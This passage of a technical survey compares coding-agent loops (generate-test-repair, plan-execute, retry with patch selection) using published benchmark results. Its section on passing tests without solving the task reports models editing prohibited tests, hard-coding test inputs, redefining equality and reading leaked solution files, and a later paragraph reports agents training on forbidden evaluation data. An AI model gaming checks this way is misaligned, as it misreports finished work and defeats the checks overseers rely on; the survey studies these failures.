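None of the four changes is statistically significant, and the largest, for Kimi, is 2.6 percentage points. Kimi used about half as many input tokens without its test files, but the tests may still have been useful, since the confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Each condition had only one run per task, and Gemini went from writing no test file to writing one on only 36.8% of tasks.

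Agents in the experiment could still test their code by running the project's existing tests or typing short checks straight into the shell. Many of the new test files also printed values rather than checking them. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four print statements for every assertion, which fails if a condition is false. A printed value can give a model useful information about the code, but a control loop written in code can't act on it unless something judges whether the value is right.

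Rombaut suggests, based on the small differences, that test cycles built into the scaffold may matter more than the tests a model chooses to write. That is plausible, but these data can't confirm it because mini-SWE-agent has no such cycle.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

The wrong patches discussed so far passed the tests by accident. A model that can read the tests can also write a patch just to satisfy them.

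Zhong and colleagues measured this by making the tests contradict the task. In one version, they changed a single expected value, so a test might require a function to return 5 where the description implies 4. In another, they kept the original test and added one that contradicts it, so no program can pass both without cheating. They told models to follow the description and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so any pass counts as cheating.

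On SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. A model might suspect that the description of such a task is out of date, although the instructions addressed that possibility. That explanation doesn't apply to tasks with contradictory tests, but GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of them. On short programming problems with one changed value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

Some models edited the tests, although the instructions prohibited it. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer. A few solutions redefined equality so that every comparison returned true, or counted the calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call.

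Allowing several submissions in a repair loop raised the average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on ordinary tasks rose by three points. One possible reason is that models could not stop and report a problem, because the loop continued until the tests passed or the rounds ran out. When the researchers let models flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

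Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered the pass rate on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only let models see them but not edit them, which blocked Claude Opus 4.1's main method of cheating. Models could still write code for particular test inputs.

Newer models still seem to cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and all four cheated on between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. Results depend heavily on the prompt, so these rates don't show a trend since 2025. On short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues had cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions. The same four newer models cheated at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, another cheating benchmark. Unlike ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie mostly uses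 problems that can be solved honestly, which may explain much of the gap.

Roth and colleagues also built a benchmark that measures whether agents read leaked answers. They put a folder with the solution and the grader's tests in each of 89 terminal tasks and logged every access. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs without a warning and in 15.9% after a general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities. It never opened them when told not to access solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less responsive to warnings and still opened them in 16.3% of runs after an instruction that named the folder.

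The figures from runs without a warning are hard to interpret because the folder's README described the contents but didn't forbid anyone to read them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 openly reported that it had used them and offered to start again. The runs with a general warning are better evidence. Half of the first accesses in those runs came within the first quarter of the run, which suggests that agents weren't turning to the files only after repeated failures. A cap on repair rounds would therefore do little to prevent early access.

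*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists similar shortcuts in recorded coding runs, such as code that branches on sample inputs or file names from the visible tests. Failure reports often contain these inputs and names. One defence is to repair against some tests and hold back others for a final check, which code written for particular inputs is more likely to fail.

### When checks are worth their cost

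Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, kept the final check separate from the tests the agent could use while working. Jain asked Codex to build a web service for product searches and orders, and ran ten attempts in each of two conditions. In one, the agent had only a detailed description of the service. In the other, it also had precise API specifications with examples, and tools that tested its work against them as it went. Jain calls these specifications and tools a "behavioral harness", using "harness" to mean something narrower than the whole scaffold. After each attempt, Jain used 178 acceptance tests that the agent had never seen to decide whether the service was acceptable.

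| Model | Extra specifications and checks | Accepted runs | Average tokens | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 10 of 10 | 1.08 million | 6 min 51 s | $0.406 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 10 of 10 | 11.33 million | 19 min 53 s | $2.679 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 3 of 10 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 10 of 10 | – | – | $0.273 |

GPT-6 Sol, the stronger model, passed every time without the package, so adding it only raised the cost. Jain had expected it to save tokens. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna was unreliable without the package but passed every time with it, and each of those runs cost a third less than a run of Sol without the package.

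Luna's improvement is unlikely to be luck. If the package had no effect, a gap this wide would appear in about three of every 1,000 such experiments. Sol's ten passes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit for Sol.

Luna mostly failed on details. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of the experiment by an AI agent called Foma, the rejected services still passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. Some returned the wrong status code when an order timed out, and one looked for its access key under the wrong name. A precise specification might have prevented some of these errors without repair. Jain supplied the specifications and the checks together, so the experiment can't show how much of Luna's gain came from the loop. It also covers only one new service, with an unusually detailed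 description and both models at low reasoning effort.

For a model that usually succeeds on its first try, Jain recommends dropping the continuous checks and running the acceptance tests once at the end. This would be close to what Hermes does, except that the tests would come from outside the agent. Jain has not yet measured how well this approach works.

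## Plan-execute: deciding the steps before taking them

In a plan-execute loop, the agent lists its steps before it changes any code, then works through the list. For the Django username bug, the plan might be to find the validators, correct both patterns and test each with an invalid username. A ReAct agent may take the same steps without listing them first.

An early source is Plan-and-Solve prompting, which Lei Wang and colleagues published in 2023 as an improvement on chain of thought. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, describe it as dividing reasoning into a planning stage and an execution stage. In coding agents, "planning" has since come to cover three different arrangements:

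- a to-do list that the model writes and may rewrite
- a plan mode, in which the scaffold withholds write access until planning is over
- fixed phases, an order of work that a programmer has written into the code

In practice, these designs differ in how they handle a model that ignores the plan. A to-do list does nothing to stop it. In a plan mode, the scaffold blocks the edit. With fixed phases, the model can't depart from the plan because the code calls it only for the current phase.

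### To-do lists, plan modes and fixed phases

For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps a to-do list through a tool named `update_plan`. The system prompt instructs the model to call this tool first on any task of about three steps or more. Each call contains the complete list, with exactly one item marked as in progress. Before every later step, the scaffold adds the current list to the model's input, so compaction can't summarise it away. Old copies don't stay in the conversation, so they don't add to its length. But the list is only text, and nothing requires a code edit to match the item in progress.

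Plan modes are common in commercial products. Barbaste and colleagues found one in each of the four agents from model companies, and they describe the design as plan-execute added to ReAct. While the agent is planning, the scaffold blocks some of its actions. In Mistral Vibe's plan mode, the model can write only to the plan file. To start coding, it must call a tool that requests a review of the plan, and the scaffold restores write access only after the review. Earlier versions relied on the prompt alone to prevent edits.

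Cline has plan and act modes too, but the model switches between them itself with a tool call. Rombaut notes that each mode has its own model setting, so a developer can plan with an expensive model and act with a cheaper one. Aider's architect mode makes a similar split in a fixed order. One model plans the change, then an "editor" model writes the edits from that plan.

AutoCodeRover, a research agent for fixing bugs, searches the code first and then writes a patch. During the search, the model has eight tools, all for reading or searching. It can look up a class or method by name in an index of the parsed code, but it can't edit files or run commands. The search lasts up to 15 rounds, and each query returns at most three results in full. The model describes its searches in ordinary prose, and a second model call turns them into structured tool calls.

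In AutoCodeRover's patch phase, the model has no tools and writes a patch from the code excerpts that the search collected. These excerpts don't list steps, and they are a plan only in the sense that they largely determine where the change can go. Agentless hard-codes its whole pipeline, and Prometheus arranges its phases as a graph.

### The case for planning first

Planning may keep a long run coherent. After 80 steps, the bug report is thousands of lines of logs back in the context, and a short list of the remaining steps could stop the model from losing track of the task. A plan also lets a person check the approach before any code changes, so plan approval is a natural point for oversight. A reviewer can see that a five-line plan targets the wrong module much more quickly than they could work this out from a finished patch.

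Planning can also make the work cheaper. The agent may take fewer unnecessary steps, or a cheaper model can write the edits after a better one has planned them. Rombaut found that cost was the main reason agents used more than one model.

The main objection to plan-execute is that the agent plans before it has gathered evidence. Fan and colleagues' agent receives a reminder on its first turn to write a plan before taking any other action, so the first version is based only on the task description.

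### A bug whose cause the plan misses

Suppose users complain that their profile page still shows their old display name after they change it. From this report, an agent might write the following plan:

1. Find the code that saves the profile.
2. Correct it so that the new name reaches the database.
3. Add a test that changes a name and reloads the page.
4. Run the tests.

The agent finds the saving code, sees a condition that looks wrong and rewrites it. It then adds a test that checks the name in the database and on the page. The database check passes, but the page check fails. The agent restores the original saving code and gets the same result, so the saving code was not at fault. The page comes from a cache that keeps each profile for an hour, and no code clears the entry when the name changes.

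An agent with a to-do list can recover from this quite easily. It replaces the remaining items with new ones: find the cache code, clear the entry after a name change, and rerun the test. But the model has to make that update itself, or every later call will include an outdated list about the saving code.

Mistral Vibe's plan mode probably wouldn't have exposed the cause any sooner, because it lets the agent write only to the plan file, and adding the test means writing to another file. The reviewer would have approved a change to the saving code, and the agent would then have made a change to the cache that nobody had approved in advance.

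The bug is hardest for agents with fixed phases. If AutoCodeRover's search collects only the saving code, the model in the patch phase has no tool for finding the cache. Two optional stages before the search can help. One writes a test that reproduces the bug. The other ranks methods, scoring highest those that failing tests run often and passing tests run rarely, and shows the search model the top five. In this example, the ranking might have pointed to the cache before the search began. Other agents can similarly reproduce the bug before planning.

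### What happened when researchers removed the to-do list

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of their to-do list by running the agent with and without it. The version without the list lacked the `update_plan` tool, the instructions about it and the reminders. The two versions otherwise used the same ReAct loop, tools, 128,000-token context window, compaction method and 300-step limit. The model could still plan in its own reasoning, so the experiment tests this list rather than planning in general.

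They ran three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Each arrow in the table goes from the result without the list to the result with it.

| Model | SWE-bench tasks solved | SWE-bench cost per task | Terminal-Bench tasks solved | Terminal-Bench cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
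| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that planning raises success for weaker models and mainly saves money for stronger ones. Their evidence for weaker models comes only from the 30B model. Its gain on SWE-bench is the only statistically significant one of the eight differences in success rate. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 12 tasks with planning and eight without.

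The 30B model improved mostly because it stopped ending runs so early. The list raised the median length of its SWE-bench runs from five turns to 40 and cut the share of runs that ended without an edit from 68.6% to 27.8%.

The edits don't seem to have improved. A run can't solve a SWE-bench task without an edit, so among runs that made one, the 30B model solved about 43% without the list and about 35% with it. The additional runs that reached an edit may have been on harder tasks, which would lower the second figure. Still, a scaffold that prevented the model from stopping before its first edit might have produced some of the same gain, and Fan and colleagues didn't test one.

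The two strongest models took fewer turns with the list. On SWE-bench, the median run fell from 108 turns to 74 for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Most of the dropped turns were checks after an edit, which Fan and colleagues call redundant. The 550B model's cost per solved task fell from about $4.88 to $3.54.

Some of those checks may have been useful. The 550B model solved ten fewer SWE-bench tasks with the list, and Mistral solved two fewer. Differences this small could easily be chance, but one run per task is also too few to rule out a real loss of a point or two.

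The 120B model doesn't fit the pattern well. On SWE-bench, the to-do list raised its cost without helping it solve more tasks, and the share of runs without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%. On Terminal-Bench, its cost fell by about a quarter. Model size alone therefore doesn't predict how a to-do list will affect results, so developers would need to test one on their own model and tasks.

### How often agents keep to their plans

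A plan is less useful to a reviewer if the agent doesn't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fail to follow their plans. They had each of three models write a plan, then gave it as text to an ordinary ReAct loop running the same model. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, ALFWorld and two benchmarks of website use, and they ran every set-up with three random seeds.

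A program then compared each plan with the agent's actions. It discarded plan text that didn't describe an action and used rules specific to each benchmark to match the remaining steps to what the agent did. A run counted as following its plan only if every step the program could score had a match in the right order, though the agent could take extra actions in between.

On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed its plan in 25.4% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 23.5% and Gemma-4-26B in 12.1%. Rates were higher on WebArena, one of the website benchmarks, ranging from 42% to 68%. The models followed longer plans less often. On SWE-bench, Qwen followed 22.3% of its plans with four or five steps and 13.6% of those with six or seven.

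These rates are low partly because the scoring counts a whole plan as failed if the agent misses one step. If an agent had a 75% chance of carrying out each step in order, independently of the others, it would complete a five-step plan only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the time. The SWE-bench figures for DeepSeek and Qwen could therefore come from agents that follow most of their steps.

The measurement is also rather noisy. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. The program was about as reliable as a second person, but people found the question hard too. Nobody checked the program against human judgement on coding tasks.

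Oota and colleagues also limited runs to 24 actions in the environment, fewer than the median run took for any model in Pigott's experiment, so some agents probably ran out of actions before they finished their plans. In a separate test, the scaffold itself gave DeepSeek the steps of a fixed plan in order. DeepSeek completed an average of only 1.4 of its 4.8 steps on SWE-bench.

Oota and colleagues also tested whether enforcing a plan in code led to more solved tasks. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

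| Model | No plan | Plan as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Enforced, revised along the way | Subgoals given to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 |

Adding the plan as text helped only Qwen. Enforcing a fixed plan helped Qwen and Gemma a lot but not DeepSeek, the strongest of the three. This resembles Fan and colleagues' result, in which the weakest model gained the most from extra structure.

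The best results came from a scaffold in which one model call divides the task into subgoals and other calls carry them out. These agents probably didn't succeed by completing their plans. In one run of the benchmark, Oota and colleagues counted completed steps and found that DeepSeek finished its whole plan on only 0.5% of tasks with this scaffold. Nearly all of its successes must therefore have come from unfinished plans.

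Some of the gain may come from extra computation instead. Running plain ReAct three times and letting a model choose the best run raised Qwen's result from 17.9% to 30.4%, close to the 33.0% it reached with subgoals.

People who approve plans should be cautious given these results, since the agent may well do something else afterwards. The quality of the plan may not predict success well either. On ALFWorld, another model graded the plans from 0 to 3, and the grades correlated with success at 0.18 at most. But average grades were mostly between 2.4 and 2.9, so there were probably few bad plans to compare with the good ones.

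### Does revising the plan help?

One defense of planning is that the agent can change its plan when new evidence arrives, as in the profile-page example. Oota and colleagues' results offer limited support for this. When the models could revise an enforced plan, DeepSeek did 2.3 points better, which is within the variation between seeds, while Qwen did 6.4 points worse and Gemma 7.7 points worse.

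Ning and colleagues tested revision more directly. The model wrote its plan as a short program of tool calls. While the program ran, a reviewing model could leave it alone or change it, up to replacing all the remaining steps. The tasks involved files, simulated households and apps rather than bugs in a repository.

On 20 file tasks, the agent solved 13 when the reviewer could not change the program. When the reviewer could revise it freely, the agent solved 15 or 16 if the reviewer reasoned at length, but only 10 to 13 if the reviewer answered quickly. Over 585 app tasks, revision raised the number solved from 414 to 416. On one set of 87 household tasks, it raised the number solved from 85 to 87 but used about 30 times as many output tokens. On another set of 134 household tasks, it lowered the number solved from 134 to 127.

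All versions of the agent could still make a new plan when a piece of the program finished, so the experiment shows the value of interrupting a plan midway. It provides little evidence about agents that can never change their plans.

Revising too often can also do harm. Ning and colleagues replayed two failed runs in which the agent was organising files. In both, the reviewer had already written a replacement plan that would have worked, but a later revision interrupted it. A new plan needs time to run before anyone can judge it. In the profile-page example, the failed page check is a good reason to change the plan, whereas a review after every few steps may prompt changes when nothing has gone wrong.

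## Retry: several attempts and a choice among them

A retry loop starts the task again from a clean copy of the repository, whereas revising a plan continues the current run. The loop usually makes several attempts and then uses some rule to choose one result. For the Django username bug, a scaffold might run five separate attempts and submit the patch that passes the most tests.

Developers also use "retry" when the scaffold resends a request that timed out at the model's provider, which can get past a network fault but adds no new attempt at the task. They also use it for another pass through a generate-test-repair loop, where the model continues from the code it has already changed with the failure report in its context, whereas a fresh attempt starts without those changes or the report.

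Some designs fall in between. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) defines "sequential refinement" as a series of attempts, each of which reads the record of the previous one. If tests are available, the loop returns an attempt that passed, and otherwise it returns the last one. These attempts aren't independent, so the formulas below don't apply.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

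Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3 and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

In practice p is unknown. A researcher could run n attempts, count the c correct ones and put c/n into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased estimate. They used

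1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If three of ten attempts are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252 ≈ 92%. Another set of ten attempts might have one success or five and give a different estimate. If p is really 0.3, these estimates average out at the correct 83%, whereas putting c/n into the first formula gives about 76% on average.

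A benchmark's average pass rate isn't enough to predict pass@k. If an agent has p = 0.3 on every task, pass@5 is 83%. If it has p = 0.6 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the rest, the average is still 30%, but pass@5 is about 49%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

Real benchmarks look more like the second case. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. One attempt solved 15.9% of the issues. Five attempts solved 29.6%, but would have solved 58% if every issue had been equally hard. With 250 attempts, the model solved 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

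The five attempts also cost only $10.80 for the whole benchmark, while a single attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. But Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A developer without those tests would have to choose among the five patches.

### Agentless: forty patches and a vote

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether fixing bugs required an autonomous agent at all. Their pipeline calls GPT-4o at fixed points and never lets it decide what to do next. It first narrows down where to edit:

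1. The model reads the issue and a tree of file names, and lists suspicious files. A text-similarity search suggests others, and the pipeline keeps three.
2. The model sees only the class and function headers in those files, and picks the relevant ones.
3. The model reads the full code of those parts and names the places to edit. The pipeline repeats this step to get four sets of locations.

For each set, the model writes ten patches from the same code excerpts, which makes 40 in total. It writes each patch without seeing the others or any test results.

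To choose one patch, the pipeline first runs the project's existing tests, except those that the model expects a correct fix to change, and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It also has the model write up to 40 versions of a test for the reported bug, removes any that don't reproduce the bug on the original code, and uses the most common of the rest. It discards patches that fail this test, unless they all fail. Finally, it submits the most common remaining patch, ignoring differences in formatting and comments.

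Suppose 22 of the 40 patches for the username bug fix only the first pattern, 14 fix both and four break something else. The existing tests may catch the last four, but they don't cover this bug, so the partial fix would pass them and win a vote. A new test that checks both validators with a bad username would remove the 22 partial fixes and leave the 14 correct ones.

On SWE-bench Lite, voting alone solved 77 of the 300 issues. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the new tests raised it to 96, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. For 126 issues, at least one of the 40 patches was right. The new tests helped even though many were faulty. The pipeline found a test that reproduced the bug for 213 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed when Xia and colleagues applied the official fix.

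Sharing the search for edit locations saves money, but if the search misses the right function, all 40 patches will probably be wrong. The four sets of locations combined covered the official edit locations on only 56% of issues, although a fix elsewhere can also be correct. Using four sets still helped, since 40 patches from four sets solved 96 issues, compared with 88 from a single set.

Another weakness of Agentless, according to *PatchPilot* (2025), is that it can't go back and improve its patches if they all fail the checks. The design has lasted nevertheless, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version, with both kinds of tests and a majority vote, to evaluate newer reasoning models.

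### Full attempts and a reviewer in SWE-agent

SWE-agent has an optional loop called RetryAgent, which repeats the entire run. Each attempt is a full ReAct trajectory in which the model searches, edits and tests. The developer can supply a list of configurations for RetryAgent to use in turn, so the second attempt may use a different model or different tools. A reviewer model then picks one of the finished attempts.

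This helps when the first diagnosis is wrong. In the profile-page example from the previous section, one attempt might rewrite the saving code while another starts from the page and finds the cache. If Agentless searched only the saving code, all its patches would start from the wrong excerpts. However, RetryAgent has to repeat the search on every attempt.

Rombaut distinguishes sampling, which generates independent attempts, from iteration, which uses feedback to improve one attempt. Agentless only samples, while RetryAgent does both because each of its attempts has its own feedback loop. Rombaut found that, of the nine agents in which the model controls the loop, six only iterate, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. Users can still start several runs of these agents by hand and compare the results.

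### The selection gap

The selection gap is the difference between how often at least one attempt is right and how often the chosen attempt is right. It was already large in Chen, Tworek and colleagues' work on short Python functions. Their best model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was right for 77.5% of the problems, but the sample to which the model assigned the highest probability was right for only 44.5%.

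Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measure how much of the possible gain a selector captures:

recovery = (chosen − single) / (any − single).

GPT-5.4 nano attempted each SWE-bench Verified task eight times, using mini-SWE-agent. Model judges rejected doubtful patches and compared the rest in pairs to choose one. "Single" is the pass rate of one attempt, "chosen" is the pass rate of the selected attempts, and "any" is the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt.

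Three other experiments allow the same calculation. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. *FunDM* (2026) used existing OpenHands runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B on 100 tasks that each had at least one correct run. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) ran a smaller Qwen3-Coder model 16 times per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

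| Attempts per task | Single | Chosen | Any | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 78% |
| 3, each by a different model | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 25% |
| About 8 by Qwen3-Coder-480B | 54.9 | 74.0 | 100 | 42% |
| 16 by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 39.6 | 54.2 | 65.6 | 56% |

The rows show that pass@k can greatly overstate what a user would get, but they don't show which method is best, because they use different judges and the third uses different tasks. In the second row, selection beat the best of the three models by only 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500, and it required running all three.

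The first row is the most encouraging for retry. With three judge votes per pair of patches, the small model's system solved 76.2% of tasks at $1.10 each. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite a result of 76.4% at $1.05 for a single attempt by the larger Claude Opus 4.5. The settings differed, so this isn't a precise price comparison, but eight attempts by the small model seem to have roughly matched one by the larger model.

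### Votes, tests, judges and trained verifiers

Raghavendra and colleagues compared several selectors on the same sets of 16 patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests, reference patches and checklists, and GPT-5 was the judge. The figures are again percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Selector | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
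| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| New tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a reference patch | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Judge reads the issue and patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Judge grades the patch against a checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Choosing the patch most similar to the others is a form of majority vote. It needs no further model calls and beat random choice by 8 to 11 points. It works when correct patches resemble one another and wrong ones vary. If the most common patch contains a mistake, more attempts make that patch more certain to be chosen. Brown and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of mathematics problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share solved by majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

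The new tests did only slightly better than the vote. A test has to run in the project's environment and separate right patches from wrong ones, and Egashira and colleagues found that agents are often poor at writing such tests. Stronger tests could easily change the order of the table.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository and wrote a checklist of weighted requirements, covering things like the scope of the edit and the behaviour requested in the issue. GPT-5 then marked each requirement as met or not met without running the code. The checklists added 3.5 to 4 points over a judge given only the issue and the patch. But Claude is probably a much better programmer than either Qwen model, so a developer with access to it might do better by having it write the fix.

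Raghavendra and colleagues didn't compare any verifiers trained specifically to choose patches. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two designs for such verifiers. One scores each patch separately, which requires scores that are comparable across patches. The other compares patches with each other, which avoids that requirement but takes more calls. Eight patches make 28 pairs, and 16 make 120. Judges without special training can also use either design, but *SWE-Replay* (2026) warns that overconfidence often distorts models' quality scores.

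Better information can make a judge more accurate. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a judge access to the repository when it assessed a fixed set of patches by Qwen3.6-27B. Its accuracy at telling right patches from wrong ones rose from 54% to 59%, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%.

In theory, repeated voting could make even this weak judge reliable. If each vote were independent and right 59% of the time, a majority of 101 votes would be right about 97% of the time. But real votes probably tend to be wrong about the same pairs. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, going from one vote per pair to three added 0.7 points, and further votes added little.

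A selector can also favour attempts that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored its predictions on flights the agents never saw. Ten of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. The seven highest-scoring runs were among them. A random set of ten runs has about a one in five chance of including at least one of those seven, and a rule based only on score would then choose one of them.

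Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore rejected rule-breaking runs before choosing the best of the rest. The starting program scored 0.715, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.741 with one attempt, 0.749 with three and 0.755 with ten. The lowest scores improved the most, so extra attempts mostly protected against an unusually bad run.

### When more attempts stop helping

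Increasing the number of GPT-5.4 nano attempts from eight to 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one correct patch only from 79.0% to 79.2%. If each attempt had the same 67% chance of success on every task, eight attempts would have solved nearly all of the tasks. Of the tasks that the full system missed, 89% had no correct patch among the eight attempts, so a better judge could not have picked one.

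Some of these failures may come from the benchmark itself. OpenAI's audit showed that some of its tests reject correct patches, and running the agent again won't help with those.

An agent can solve other tasks, but only rarely on a given attempt. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, it needs seven attempts if each has a 30% chance of succeeding, 76 if each has a 3% chance and 767 if each has a 0.3% chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the resulting plateau, where each new problem often takes exponentially more computation once the agent has solved the easy ones.

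Using different models can help, because they tend to fail on different tasks. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) pooled patches from several systems on SWE-bench Verified. The best system solved 396 of the 500 tasks, while at least one system solved 443. The paper's own method, which combines parts of different patches instead of choosing one whole patch, solved 426. RetryAgent can use these differences by changing models between attempts, as long as its reviewer picks the right result.

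### Starting again or continuing

Retry has an advantage over repair when the earlier steps are misleading. After a model has spent 40 steps on the wrong diagnosis, its context repeats that diagnosis throughout, while a new attempt might avoid it. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the weaker results of sequential sampling mainly to a lack of exploration.

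A run may go wrong before the agent's first code edit. *PAUSE* (2026) rewound 223 failed OpenHands runs to the last thought before that edit and let the agent continue. Only nine succeeded, or 13 when the model first reconsidered its approach. The agent had already failed these tasks, so starting from scratch might not have done much better.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Researchers chose points in 30 failed runs where restarting looked better than continuing, and ran eight fresh attempts for each, using only the remaining budget. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But the researchers chose the points using measured chances of success, which an agent wouldn't normally have during a run. They calculated that restarting every run at step 10 would lower the success rate by seven percentage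 points, because it would also end runs that would have succeeded.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) used a trained predictor to choose which runs to stop after 20,000 tokens and restart with what remained of the original token budget. Restarting solved fewer tasks and used more tokens than continuing in 216 of 224 configurations. The new attempt had to explore the repository again, and at least 91% of coding runs needed more tokens than it had left. Retry is therefore a poor choice when setup or exploration uses much of the token budget.

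If the budget allows complete attempts, starting again can save tokens because each new run begins with a short context. In the earlier example, one run of 100 steps sent 5,050,000 input tokens, while five runs of 20 steps would send 1,050,000. This helps only if 20 steps are enough, and the median runs in Pigott's experiment took at least 33.

A weak verifier limits both retry and repair. The earlier repair calculation gave every round the same odds, so it also applies to a retry loop that stops at the first passing patch. About 23% of accepted patches would again be wrong. Retry offers one protection because the model starts each attempt without the failure report and can't tailor its patch to it. A retry loop can also collect several passing patches and use a second selector to choose among them. Repair makes more sense when the report is accurate and the remaining fault is small, such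 as a missing quotation mark in an otherwise correct patch.

The two approaches also combine well in some cases. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 100 agents into teams of ten, let each team collaborate, and kept the best team's result. They tested this on 12 long tasks where a verifier could score every attempt, including writing formal proofs and code for graphics chips. The teams beat 100 independent agents on ten of the tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where it was tried. Wang and colleagues explain that a single large team scores higher on average than independent agents do, but gets only one attempt where they get many.

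## Tree search: branching from partial solutions

Tree search returns to an intermediate step instead of starting over as a retry loop does, so several attempts can share their early steps. With the profile-page bug, an agent might spend ten steps setting up the project and reproducing the stale name, then try two different fixes from that point. A retry loop would repeat the ten steps for each fix.

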